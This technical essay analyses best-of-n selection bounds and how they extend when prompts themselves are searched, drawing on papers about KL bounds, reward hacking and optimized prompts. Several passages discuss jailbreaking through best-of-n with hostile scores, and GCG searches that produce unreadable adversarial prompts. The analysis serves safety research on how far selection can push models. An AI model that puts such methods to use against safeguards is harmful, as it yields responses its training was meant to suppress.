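# Which base measure bounds selection when the prompt itself is searched

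## What does the best-of-n bound say, and what does it hold fixed?

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. Someone draws n responses to the same request, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers use it to pick more helpful answers, and researchers use it as a baseline for more elaborate techniques. It appeals to people who work on AI safety partly because the selected responses can move only a limited distance from the model's ordinary output, and that limit depends only on n, whatever the score rewards.

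That limit assumes that all n responses answer the same prompt. People now also search over prompts, trying many wordings and keeping the one that scores best, and it is much less clear what the limit would bound in that case. The bound comes first because its proof shows exactly where it relies on the prompt being fixed.

### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The prompt x is the text the model receives before it responds, such as instructions, a question or an earlier conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampler picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The response distribution p(y|x) is the set of probabilities the unmodified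 model gives to all responses after prompt x. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) write the model in this form in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, as a map from prompts to distributions over responses.

A score is a number attached to a response. It may come from a test, such as whether a program runs correctly, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. Huang and colleagues distinguish the score used for selection from the response's true quality, which the person running the selection usually cannot observe.

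Two measures of improbability recur below. The surprisal of a string is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so a one-in-a-million response has a surprisal of 13.8 nats. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions. For a new response distribution q and the original p, it is

KL(q‖p) = average of log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ], over responses y drawn from q.

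The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions agree. A KL of 2 nats means that responses drawn from q are, in a geometric average, about 7.4 times as probable under q as under p. The base measure is the distribution in the denominator of the ratio q/p, against which selection is measured. For best-of-n, it is p(y|x).

### No outcome becomes more than n times as likely

Take any set A of responses, for instance all those that contain working instructions for a poison. Let p(A|x) be the probability that one ordinary response falls in A. The selected response is one of the n draws, so it can lie in A only if at least one of the draws does. The probability that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and here each has probability p(A|x). Hence

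q(A|x) ≤ n · p(A|x).

The proof doesn't use the score, so the inequality holds for any score, including a broken one or one designed to find members of A. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one individually follows p(y|x). If they are independent, the bound tightens slightly to 1 − (1 − p(A|x))ⁿ. The two bounds are almost equal for rare outcomes.

Selecting the best of n samples can lower a response's surprisal by at most log n nats. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) state the inequality in terms of the density ratio q(y|x)/p(y|x), which never exceeds n.

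The bound limits how much more likely best-of-n can make rare behaviour, but it doesn't prevent best-of-n from nearly eliminating some ordinary behaviour. If the lowest-scoring response has probability one half, best-of-n returns it only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, bounds the reverse KL divergence, which averages over ordinary responses instead of selected ones, by n − 1 − log n. At n = 1000, that allows 992 nats.

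### The KL formula

The ratio q/p never exceeds n, so the KL divergence, which is the average of the ratio's logarithm, is at most log n. Accounting for how often the ratio reaches n gives a tighter bound.

Each response has a percentile u, the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt scores no higher. We assume for now that scores vary continuously, with no ties and no single response carrying a noticeable share of the probability. The percentile of an ordinary response is then uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent percentiles is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so the highest has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through this case. The density is also the ratio q/p, and it reaches n only at u = 1.

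The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The subtracted term approaches 1 as n grows, so for large n the formula is about one nat below log n. Sixteen draws give 1.84 nats, a thousand give 5.91, and a million give 12.8. People describe best-of-n as a mild form of optimization because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the distance.

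### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For some years researchers treated this expression as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, and Mroueh lists six papers from 2020 on that did so. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence and does not equal it in general.

Their counterexample has two possible responses, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, so q(0) = 1/2ⁿ and q(1) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of returning 1 approaches one, which is double its original value. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps increasing.

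| n | log n | log n − (n−1)/n | True KL with two equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 12.82 | 0.69 |

The failure comes from the assumption that no single response has noticeable probability. A real response covers a range of percentiles of width p(y|x), and we can't tell from the response alone where in that range the draw fell. By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh uses this inequality to prove the bound even when several responses share a score and the set of responses is infinite, whereas Beirami and colleagues had assumed distinct scores and finitely many responses. Mroueh also shows that equality holds when each response has its own score and the scores follow a continuous, strictly increasing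 distribution. No model with a finite set of responses meets these conditions.

How far the formula overshoots depends on the prompt. If no response has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For sixteen draws and δ of one in a million, that is less than a thousandth of a nat. Long free-form answers usually have probabilities this small, because the probability of any exact wording is a product of many factors below one, but short factual answers do not. When they asked Gemma 9B, a Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about twenty draws. As a rough test, they multiply n by the base model's probability of the selected response. The formula is nearly exact if the product is far below one, but the error may be of any size if the product is far above one.

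The formula fails when the set of responses is finite and one of them scores highest. With enough draws, best-of-n returns that response almost every time, and the KL divergence levels off at the response's surprisal under the base model, which is log 2 in the two-response example.

For safety purposes the error is in the harmless direction. Anyone who reported the formula as the distance travelled overstated it.

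### What the bound is good for

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that choosing the top-scoring response can make results worse when the reward model is flawed. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the tail of the response distribution, because adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is a response the reward model badly overrates. This is usually called reward hacking, where a response scores high without having the quality the score was meant to track.

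The factor-n bound limits the damage without any knowledge of where the score goes wrong. Suppose a model produces some catastrophic response once in a million tries. After best-of-16 the probability is at most 16 in a million, and after best-of-1000 at most one in a thousand. The same reasoning covers a scorer's errors in bulk. Sriraman and Block consider how often the scorer picks the wrong winner when it compares two ordinary responses, and show that the error rate grows at most N-fold when the first of the two is a best-of-N response instead. (Quantilizers, a proposed design that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution, rest on the same inequality.)

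The guarantee depends on the starting probability. If the catastrophic response has probability one in a hundred, the bound gives no useful cap for best-of-100. A rate as low as one in a million is hard to establish by testing, and a developer who has seen no catastrophic response in ten thousand samples cannot use that rate in the inequality.

The bound also measures how much work an attacker has to do. Beirami and colleagues point out that an attacker can use best-of-n with a hostile score to jailbreak a model, that is, to extract responses its training was supposed to suppress. If the wanted response has probability one in a million, the attacker needs about 693,000 independent draws for an even chance of seeing it. The bound is useful because resampling takes so many draws to reach rare behaviour.

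### The prompt on both sides of the comparison

Everything so far is conditional on x. Beirami and colleagues state their theorem for any prompt x, but the prompt is chosen before the comparison, so the theorem compares selected responses to x with ordinary responses to the same x. They also average the result over a distribution of prompts, and the bound still holds because the selected and ordinary responses answer the same prompts in the same proportions. Sriraman and Block keep the prompt "fixed throughout" and drop it from their notation, remarking that this loses no generality because one can average over prompts at the end. That is right for their purposes, but not when the score affects which prompts occur.

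Consider a user who would ordinarily send prompt x, and a search that replaces it with x′ and then takes the best of n responses. The following split is derived here, and takes nothing more than multiplying and dividing by p(y|x′):

q(y|x′) / p(y|x) = [ q(y|x′) / p(y|x′) ] × [ p(y|x′) / p(y|x) ].

The first factor is the best-of-n ratio, which is at most n. The second is the ratio of the unmodified model's probabilities for the same response under two different prompts, and it does not contain n. Its only general upper bound is 1/p(y|x), which is very large when the response is improbable.

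Suppose a model answers "Lyon" once in a million times when given x, the question about the capital of France. Let x′ be the same question followed by an instruction to reply with the word "Lyon", and suppose the model complies 99 times in 100. This makes "Lyon" 990,000 times as likely under x′ as under x. With n = 1, the best-of-n bound correctly gives a KL divergence of zero, because a single draw from x′ involves no selection among the responses to x′. The increase comes entirely from the change of prompt. It would take about 4.6 million draws from x to have the same 99 in 100 chance of getting "Lyon" at least once.

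Restricting how far the prompt's text may change does not help much either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares the two kinds of optimization and finds that a fixed number of samples bounds the KL divergence of best-of-n, but a limit on prompt length gives no useful numerical bound on the change in behaviour. A one-line instruction may change the responses completely, while a long addition may do almost nothing.

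The inequality q(A) ≤ n · p(A) comes from counting draws from a known distribution, so it also holds when the draws are prompts. But p(y|x) is a distribution over responses only and gives no probability for the prompt x′. Without that probability, we can't tell whether x′ was the best of ten ordinary prompts or a string that almost nobody would type.

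## Does the bound survive when prompts are drawn from a prior and the best is kept?

The bound survives, provided the base measure covers prompts as well as responses. We fix a prior μ(x) over prompts before the search begins and draw every candidate prompt from it. The prior could describe what people usually send or what a language model would write by itself. The mathematics is the same for any μ that the scores cannot influence, so it doesn't settle which prior to use. If a search varies only part of the prompt, such as instructions placed ahead of a user's question, μ covers that part and the rest stays fixed.

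Most of the steps below need only the argument for a fixed prompt and the definition of conditional probability. Steps without a cited source are derived here.

### A prompt and its response as one draw

Suppose someone draws a prompt x from μ and the unmodified model responds with y. The probability of the pair is

P(x, y) = μ(x) · p(y|x).

Repeating this n times gives n independent pairs, and keeping the pair with the highest score is best-of-n sampling from P. The factor-n bound applies to pairs just as it did to responses, so for any set S of pairs,

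q(S) ≤ n · P(S),

where q is now the distribution of the selected pair. The KL divergence of q from P is likewise at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the limit that Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh proved for responses. The score can depend on the prompt, on the response or on both.

Most people care about the response and not about the prompt behind it. The output mixture,

p_μ(y) = sum over all prompts x of μ(x) · p(y|x),

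is the distribution of responses when a prompt comes from μ and the model answers it once. Let E be a set of responses. If S contains every pair whose response lies in E, the inequality becomes

q(E) ≤ n · p_μ(E).

The KL bound also holds for the response alone. Discarding the prompt merges all prompt-response pairs that share a response, and by the data-processing inequality, merging can't increase a divergence.

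Searching over prompts is therefore still bounded selection when the candidates are independent draws from μ, with p_μ(y) as the base measure for the responses. The prompt the user would otherwise have sent enters the bound only as one of the many prompts to which μ gives weight.

### An example with three prompts

Suppose there are only three prompts. A is the ordinary request, B is an unusual variant, and C is a rare wording that nearly always triggers some bad event.

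| Prompt | Prior probability | Probability of the bad event | Contribution to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000009 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The contributions add up to 0.00091, the probability of the bad event under the output mixture. C makes up only a thousandth of the prior but accounts for about 99% of that probability.

Now a search draws ten prompts from the prior, ranks C above B and B above A, and sends the top-ranked prompt to the model for a single response. The search selects C if any of the ten draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 0.00996. It selects A only if all ten draws are A, which has probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. It selects B with the remaining probability, 0.086. Weighting the event's probability under each prompt by these selection probabilities gives an overall probability of about 0.0090,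 just under the limit of 10 × 0.00091 = 0.0091.

| Prompts drawn | Probability that the search returns C | Probability of the bad event | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00091 | 0.00091 |
| 10 | 0.00996 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.90 | none |

For small searches the limit is close to exact, because C is so rare that ten draws make it almost ten times as likely to appear. By a thousand draws, many searches find C more than once, and the extra copies don't raise the chance of finding it at least once, so the limit is looser. Beyond about 1,100 draws the limit exceeds one and no longer constrains the probability.

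The KL formula is much looser in this example. For ten draws it allows 1.40 nats, but the selected prompt's distribution diverges from the prior by only 0.13 nats. The formula overshoots when single outcomes have noticeable probability, and here prompt A has 99% of the prior probability, so most of the ten draws are copies of A.

### Several responses to each prompt

A search may also try each prompt more than once. Suppose someone draws m prompts, takes k responses to each, and keeps the best of the mk pairs. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, since one bad response is evidence that the prompt was C and that the next response will be bad as well. But each pair, taken alone, still follows P. The factor comes from adding up the probabilities that each pair lies in S, and that sum doesn't require independence. Hence

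q(S) ≤ mk · P(S).

It follows that the KL divergence is at most log(mk). We can't simply put n = mk into the tighter formula, because its derivation assumed independent draws, but a slightly weaker version holds. Let r be the distribution obtained by drawing one prompt from μ and keeping the best of k responses to it. The ratio of r to P never exceeds k. The overall winner is then the best of m independent draws from r, so its divergence from r is at most log m − (m − 1)/m. Adding the logarithms of the two ratios gives

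KL(q‖P) ≤ log(mk) − (m − 1)/m.

The factor mk depends only on the total number of responses, but how a search divides them between prompts and repetitions matters a great deal. The same three prompts illustrate this with a budget of 1,000 responses and a scorer that picks the bad event whenever it occurs.

| Prompts × responses to each | Probability of selecting the bad event |
|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.0077 |
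| 10 × 100 | 0.019 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.60 |

The limit is 0.91 in every row. Only the last search comes close to it, because the main difficulty is drawing C. Once the search has C, a single response is bad with probability 0.9, so a hundredth response adds almost nothing. A thousand responses to A alone would include a bad one with probability 0.001.

Some searches use the k responses only to rate the prompt. A developer might try m instructions on k test questions each, then use the instruction with the best average score for new questions. For a new response under that instruction, the factor is m, however large k is, because the new response is drawn from the model without further selection. Increasing k makes the instruction's score less noisy without loosening the bound. If the developer also takes the best of k′ new responses after deployment, the factor rises to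 mk′.

All of this assumes that each candidate prompt, considered on its own, follows μ. A search that uses earlier scores to choose the next prompt breaks that assumption.

### How much of the divergence comes from the prompt

The chain rule for KL divergence separates the change in prompts from the change in responses. Write the selected distribution as q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y|x), where q(x) is the distribution of the winning prompt and q(y|x) is the distribution of the response selected along with it. The logarithm of the ratio to P splits into two parts:

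log [ q(x, y) / P(x, y) ] = log [ q(x) / μ(x) ] + log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ].

Averaging both sides over the selected pairs gives

KL(q‖P) = KL( q(x) ‖ μ(x) ) + average over x from q of KL( q(y|x) ‖ p(y|x) ).

Ordinary best-of-n doesn't change the distribution of prompts, so only the last term, the response term, remains. Mroueh makes this explicit by writing the problem in terms of prompt–response pairs and requiring the new distribution to keep the original distribution of prompts. If we instead search over prompts and then sample one response as usual, the response term is zero and all of the divergence comes from the prompt.

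The bound of log(mk) nats applies only to the total divergence and does not split into log m for the prompts and log k for the responses. Suppose that every prompt led to the same response distribution. Drawing m prompts, with one response to each, would then be ordinary best-of-m over responses. The winning prompt would be no different from a typical one, so the response term would account for the whole divergence, even though k = 1 and so log k = 0.

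A search that examines all three prompts and always picks C has a prompt term of log(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats, and a response term of zero. If an observer sees only whether the event happened, its probability rises from 0.00091 under the mixture to 0.9 under the search, and the divergence is only 5.98 nats.

The missing 0.93 nats can also be calculated by applying the chain rule in the other order, response first:

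KL(q‖P) = KL( q(y) ‖ p_μ(y) ) + average over y from q of KL( q(x|y) ‖ P(x|y) ).

P(x|y) is the posterior over prompts, which is the prior reweighted by the probability that each prompt produces y. After a bad event, the posterior probability of C is 0.989, so learning that the prompt was C adds almost no information. After a harmless outcome, the posterior probability of C is 0.0001, so learning that the prompt was C adds 9.2 nats. The search produces harmless outcomes one time in ten, and these account for nearly all of the 0.93 nats that the observer loses by not seeing the prompt.

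### What one known prompt can do

The factor m applies to the average over all the prompts the search might return. People usually run a search once and then know which prompt, x\*, they have. The responses then follow p(y|x\*), and the number of draws no longer bounds this distribution.

Suppose a company runs the ten-draw search once and gives the resulting prompt to a million users, each of whom gets one response. Averaged over the search's possible results, the expected number of bad events is about 9,000. But no single result gives an expected number near 9,000. It is one if the search returned A, about 1,000 if it returned B, and about 900,000 if it returned C. The bound on the average is correct, but about one in a hundred companies that rely on it will end up with C.

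The bound on the average also limits how often a single run returns a bad prompt. If the returned prompts have an average event probability of at most m · p_μ(E), then the share of runs that return a prompt with event probability t or more is at most m · p_μ(E)/t. Otherwise those runs alone would push the average over its limit. With ten draws and t equal to one half, the chance of returning a prompt that causes the bad event at least half the time is at most 1.8%, and the true figure is 1.0%. A developer who can tolerate that risk before running the search has a usable guarantee, as long as the estimate of p_μ(E) is right.

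Once x\* is known, the limit comes from its prior probability. The mixture p_μ(y) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

p_μ(y) ≥ μ(x\*) · p(y|x\*).

Dividing by μ(x\*) gives

p(y|x\*) ≤ p_μ(y) / μ(x\*).

The KL divergence of the responses to x\* from the output mixture is therefore at most log(1/μ(x\*)), the surprisal of x\* under the prior. This holds however x\* was found, whether by exhaustive search, gradient-based search or a person's guess. For prompt C, the bound on the probability of the bad event is 0.00091/0.001 = 0.91, and the actual probability is 0.9.

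The limit is nearly exact in this example because C supplies almost all of the mixture's bad events, but it may be extremely loose for realistic prompts. A prompt of fifty tokens with an average surprisal of 3 nats per token under some prior has a total surprisal of 150 nats, so the limit allows a response to become about 10⁶⁵ times as likely. Yet someone could get such a prompt in a single draw, with no selection, because the exact wording of any long text is improbable. The factor for a search of one draw is one, because it averages over all the prompts that could have been drawn. The factor of 10⁶⁵ is also valid, but it applies only to the particular prompt the search returned.

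Much of the looseness comes from treating each wording as if it were alone. Suppose that C is really a thousand different wordings, each with prior probability one in a million and each causing the bad event nine times in ten. Applied to one wording, the limit is 910, which is useless for a probability. But the wordings all contribute to the mixture, and together they still have prior probability 0.001. More generally, let G be a group of prompts under which y is at least c times as likely as it is under x\*, for some c between 0 and 1. Keeping all the terms of the mixture that belong to G gives

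p(y|x\*) ≤ p_μ(y) / ( c · μ(G) ).

With c = 1, the limit for the thousand wordings is again 0.91. So the probability of drawing a prompt's exact text matters less than the probability of drawing any prompt with a similar effect. But finding G requires knowing how other prompts affect the model, and nobody can check them all.

The choice of prior can also make the factor look small without making anyone safer. Suppose someone lists the three prompts and gives each a prior probability of one third. The factor for choosing C is now only three, but the mixture's probability of the bad event has risen to 0.30, so the limit is 0.90. The inequality holds for every prior, so the limit is never below the actual probability under x\*. Anyone who already has x\* can estimate that probability by sampling responses to it, and will generally learn more that way. The inequality is more useful for prompts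 that nobody has found yet, because it implies that a prompt with prior probability of at least 0.001 cannot cause the bad event at more than 1,000 times the mixture's rate.

### The comparison with the ordinary prompt

A user who would have sent A faces a risk of one in a million. After the exhaustive search the risk is 0.9, an increase of 900,000 times, although the model gives one unselected response in either case. We can write this as a product:

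0.9 / 0.000001 = (0.9 / 0.00091) × (0.00091 / 0.000001) ≈ 989 × 910.

The first factor is the move from the mixture to C, and the prior probability of C limits it to 1,000. The second is the gap between the mixture and A, which exists because the prior contains prompts far more dangerous than A. Search does not cause this gap, and neither m nor μ(C) limits it.

The search counts as bounded under the new base measure partly because the baseline is worse. Whether that baseline is reasonable depends on which prompts people would otherwise send. If they already send C once in a thousand times, their existing risk is 0.00091, and a ten-draw search makes it at most ten times worse. If they only send A, the mixture includes a risk they don't face, and a guarantee relative to it hides a 910-fold increase.

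The baseline is also harder to measure than the response distribution for one prompt. A tester who knows only A could draw ten thousand responses and would have a 99% chance of seeing no bad event. The right test for p_μ(E) draws a fresh prompt from μ for every response. Even then, a thousand such draws have a 40% chance of showing no bad event, because the bad events come mostly from a prompt that is rarely drawn. Repeating each test prompt many times helps little, for the same reason that it helped the search little.

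### How much a change of context can gain

A published analysis with the same mathematical structure starts from the training data. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, suppose that a model's training text comes from a finite number of sources, which they call reference policies. Each source has its own way of answering, and each training document contains a question followed by several answers from a single source. A model that learned this data perfectly would treat the text in its context as evidence about the source. Its response distribution for question x in context h would be

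π(y|h) = sum over sources τ of P(τ|h) · π_τ(y|x),

where π_τ(y|x) is the response distribution of source τ and P(τ|h) is the probability that the text in h came from it. A different context changes the weights but leaves the sources as they are. It follows that no context can make a response more likely than the source most inclined to give it already does.

When the context contains only the question, each source's weight is its share of the training data, so π(y|x) is an output mixture with sources in place of prompts and their shares in place of μ. By the inequality for a known prompt, changing the context can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of one over the share of the source that gives it the highest probability. If that source supplied a thousandth of the data, the probability can rise by a factor of up to 1,000.

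Yu and colleagues express the difference as a number of draws. They assume that each question has one best answer, and measure regret, the average shortfall in reward compared with always giving that answer. If the best answer has probability π, the threshold for a regret of ε is (1 − ε)/π draws. For methods that sample only from the bare question, π is the probability under the mixture. They adapt a result of Huang and colleagues to show that any such method needs at least the threshold number of draws on some problem, and that best-of-n achieves a regret of at most 2ε with log(1/ε) times the threshold. Yu and colleagues' own result is a lower bound for methods that may change the context between draws. There π is the probability under the most favourable source, so the threshold is lower whenever the sources differ.

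The numbers from the three prompts show how large the difference can be. Suppose the three rows are sources instead of prompts, the "bad event" is the one answer the searcher wants, and ε = 0.01. Sampling from the bare question then has a threshold of about 1,090 draws, and best-of-n is sure to get within 0.02 after about 5,000. The threshold is only 1.1 draws if the context may change.

That second figure is a lower bound on the work, because it leaves out the draws needed to find the right context. When a search draws its prompts blindly from the prior, those extra draws cancel the gain. Drawing prompts until C appears takes 1,000 attempts on average, and drawing single responses from the mixture until the wanted answer appears takes about 1,100. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a guarantee in the same range. It shows that 2M log(1/ε) draws are enough for best-of-N to match a target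 distribution that makes hardly any response more than M times as likely as the base model does. The theorem averages over prompts from a fixed distribution, but we can apply it to prompt-response pairs by treating each pair as a response to an empty prompt. If the target is "send C and accept whatever comes back", every pair in it is exactly 1,000 times as likely as under P, so about 9,200 draws are enough to come within 0.01 of the target's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

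A blind search over prompts thus finds nothing that sampling from the output mixture wouldn't find in about the same number of draws. The assumptions of Yu and colleagues allow a search that needs fewer draws, because a method that puts high-scoring answers back into the context can shift the weights toward the right source before it has produced the best answer. Its later draws no longer come from the original mixture, so the factor n no longer applies to them.

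## How unlikely are optimized prompts, and do they act unlike ordinary ones?

When we know which prompt a search returned, the limit on its responses depends on that prompt's surprisal under the prior. This surprisal is large for real optimized prompts. Researchers have measured it for several kinds of search, using a language model's probabilities in place of μ, and found that some of the prompts are about as improbable as random tokens. But some unreadable strings produce nearly the same responses as an ordinary sentence, and a much smaller limit applies to them.

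### From perplexity to nats

Most studies report perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by the length gives the surprisal of the whole string:

surprisal = number of tokens × log(perplexity).

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni compared human and machine-made prompts in *Unnatural language processing* (2023), using tasks where a model sees a name and must supply a related fact. The machine-made prompts came from AutoPrompt, a search that uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap. Each was five tokens long, about the average length of the human prompts. One prompt for the small open model OPT-1.3b was "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y", where X is a place and Y is the continent the model must name. It did better than "X belongs to the continent of Y". Across 24 tasks, the machine-made prompts averaged 46% accuracy,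 compared with 29% for the human prompts.

The average perplexity was 400 for the human prompts and 30,300 for the machine-made ones, or 6.0 and 10.3 nats per token. Over five tokens, the surprisals are 30 and 52 nats, so the machine-made prompt is about 2.5 billion times less probable. These conversions are rough because Kervadec and colleagues measured the perplexity of the name and the prompt together, and because the logarithm of an average perplexity overstates the average surprisal. 95% of the machine-made prompts had perplexities between 2,000 and 911,000.

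Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, made longer prompts with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). This search starts from a string of tokens, uses gradients to list promising substitutions, tests a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. They report average "perplexities" under LLaMA2-7B of 11.73 for optimized prompts, 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for natural prompts. These values must be log-perplexities, in nats per token, because LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and no model can assign random tokens from it an average surprisal below log 32,000, or 10.4 nats.

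| Strings | Tokens | Nats per token | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text at perplexity 30 (illustration) | 10 | 3.4 | 34 |
| Human prompts, Kervadec and colleagues | 5 | 6.0 | 30 |
| Machine-made prompts, Kervadec and colleagues | 5 | 10.3 | 52 |
| Natural prompts, Cherepanova and Zou | 20 | 4.1 | 82 |
| Random tokens, Cherepanova and Zou | 20 | 11.6 | 231 |
| Optimized prompts, Cherepanova and Zou | 20 | 11.7 | 235 |

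Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. In *BayesPrompt*, they ran GCG to find ten-token prompts for 371 known answers. The optimized prompts often made the answer far more likely than the original question did, but they were much less probable as text. Their own method instead samples readable prompts from a posterior. All of these measurements come from open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

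### Why surprisal alone does not show strong selection

An ordinary ten-token prompt at perplexity 30 has a probability of about one in 590 trillion, which is a surprisal of 34 nats. People routinely write such prompts without any search, so that figure means little until we compare it with the usual surprisal of strings of the same length.

By that comparison the optimized prompts do stand out. At 20 tokens they exceed natural prompts by about 153 nats. But this excess still does not measure selection by a score. The KL divergence of a search's results from the prior is

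KL(q‖μ) = average surprisal of the returned prompts under μ − entropy of q,

where q is the distribution of returned prompts. The entropy is their average surprisal under q itself, and it is high when the search returns a different string on every run. For plain draws from μ the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero, however long the prompts are.

Suppose someone types 20 tokens uniformly at random and never looks at a score. The entropy is 20 × log 32,000 = 207.5 nats, and the average surprisal under LLaMA2-7B is 231.2 nats. The divergence is the difference, 23.7 nats, which is about a tenth of the surprisal and comes entirely from ignoring English.

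We know only the average surprisal of the optimized prompts, which is 234.6 nats. No distribution over 20-token strings has more entropy than the uniform one, so the divergence is at least 27.1 nats. It could be as high as 234.6 nats if the search returned the same string every time. Even the lower figure makes such prompts very hard to get by sampling from LLaMA2-7B. All 20-token strings with a surprisal of 234.6 nats or more have a combined probability of at most e^−27.1, so it would take at least some 600 billion draws on average to see one. But a person hitting random keys would get a string of about that surprisal on the first try.

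The high surprisal shows that the prompts did not come from the model's distribution of text, but it does not measure how strongly they were selected by score. GCG can start from arbitrary tokens and evaluates each substitution only by its effect on the target, so nothing in the search favors English. To measure the selection by score, we would need to know how many random strings someone must try before finding one that scores as well.

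Cherepanova and Zou also report an entropy for each kind of prompt, meant to measure how uncertain a token is given the one before it. The entropy is 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for optimized prompts and 12.06 for natural ones. These values cannot be in nats, because the maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 is 10.4 nats, but their order suggests that optimized prompts have a little structure that the perplexities do not show.

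### Unreadable twins of ordinary prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, asked whether an unreadable prompt can have the same effect as a readable one. They gave a model a natural prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process", and sampled 100 responses. They then searched for another string that made those responses as probable as possible.

Their measure of similarity is the KL divergence between the two response distributions,

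KL( p(y|natural prompt) ‖ p(y|optimized prompt) ).

They estimate the divergence from responses sampled from the natural prompt. The probabilities of those responses under the natural prompt stay constant during the search, so making the responses more probable under the new prompt is the same as lowering the estimated divergence.

The main experiment used the model Vicuna-7B and 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. As a comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the sampled responses and asked it for prompts that could have produced them. They also ran GCG starting from arbitrary tokens (a "cold start") and from one of GPT-4's suggestions (a "warm start"). The divergences below come from their examples.

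| Natural prompt | GPT-4's reconstruction | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process | 16.3 nats | 4.4 nats |
| Name two ways to aerate soil | 19.4 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 nats | 1.6 nats |
| I started eating healthier | 41.8 nats | 23.9 nats |
| Explain "I see not the waves but the hand of God" | 1.2 nats | 1.2 nats |

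The optimized prompt for star formation was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which people would call a better paraphrase, but the optimized prompt produced responses closer to those from the original prompt. In the last row, GPT-4 had almost recovered the original wording, and the search did not improve on it.

Over all 100 prompts, the warm-start search beat GPT-4's reconstruction 92% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The cold-start search won 54% of the time. The comparison favours the search in one respect, because GCG used the model's probabilities, while GPT-4 was given only the responses. It doesn't show that unreadable prompts are better at matching the original than readable ones, since the original is itself readable and matches perfectly.

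The matches were also often loose. On Pythia, a family of open models, Melamed and colleagues used cold starts and prompts from another dataset. The average divergence on the model used for the search ranged from 13 nats for the smallest model to 21 for the second largest. For this method, 4 nats is therefore a good result, and 1.6 is unusually good.

Melamed and colleagues then tried to make the twins more readable by adding a fluency penalty, a term in the search objective that counts against improbable prompts. The resulting prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but the unpenalized prompts matched the originals better in 70% of comparisons. The penalized prompts still matched better than GPT-4's reconstructions 81% of the time. A heavier penalty gave more probable text and a worse match. Single examples are hard to compare because the two searches sometimes began from different GPT-4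 suggestions. For "When were atomic weapons first used?" the penalized search reached 0.7 nats and the unpenalized one 4.4, but the penalized search had started from a much closer paraphrase.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also found in 2026 that the starting point mattered. Penalized GCG still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but starting from a readable prompt brought its results much closer to the fluency of real questions.

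Restricting the search to tokens that occur in English text did not worsen the results, and the restricted search beat GPT-4 94% of the time. The strange characters in many optimized prompts are therefore not essential to their effect.

### How the unreadable strings work

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed optimized prompts token by token. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B and 208 ten-token prompts. When the model always chose the most probable next token, each prompt made it produce exactly the same continuation as a natural passage.

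About a fifth of the tokens in the optimized prompts could be deleted without changing the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the search includes these tokens because it fixes the prompt's length in advance. The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it often led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the continuation was about as common as pairs in natural text.

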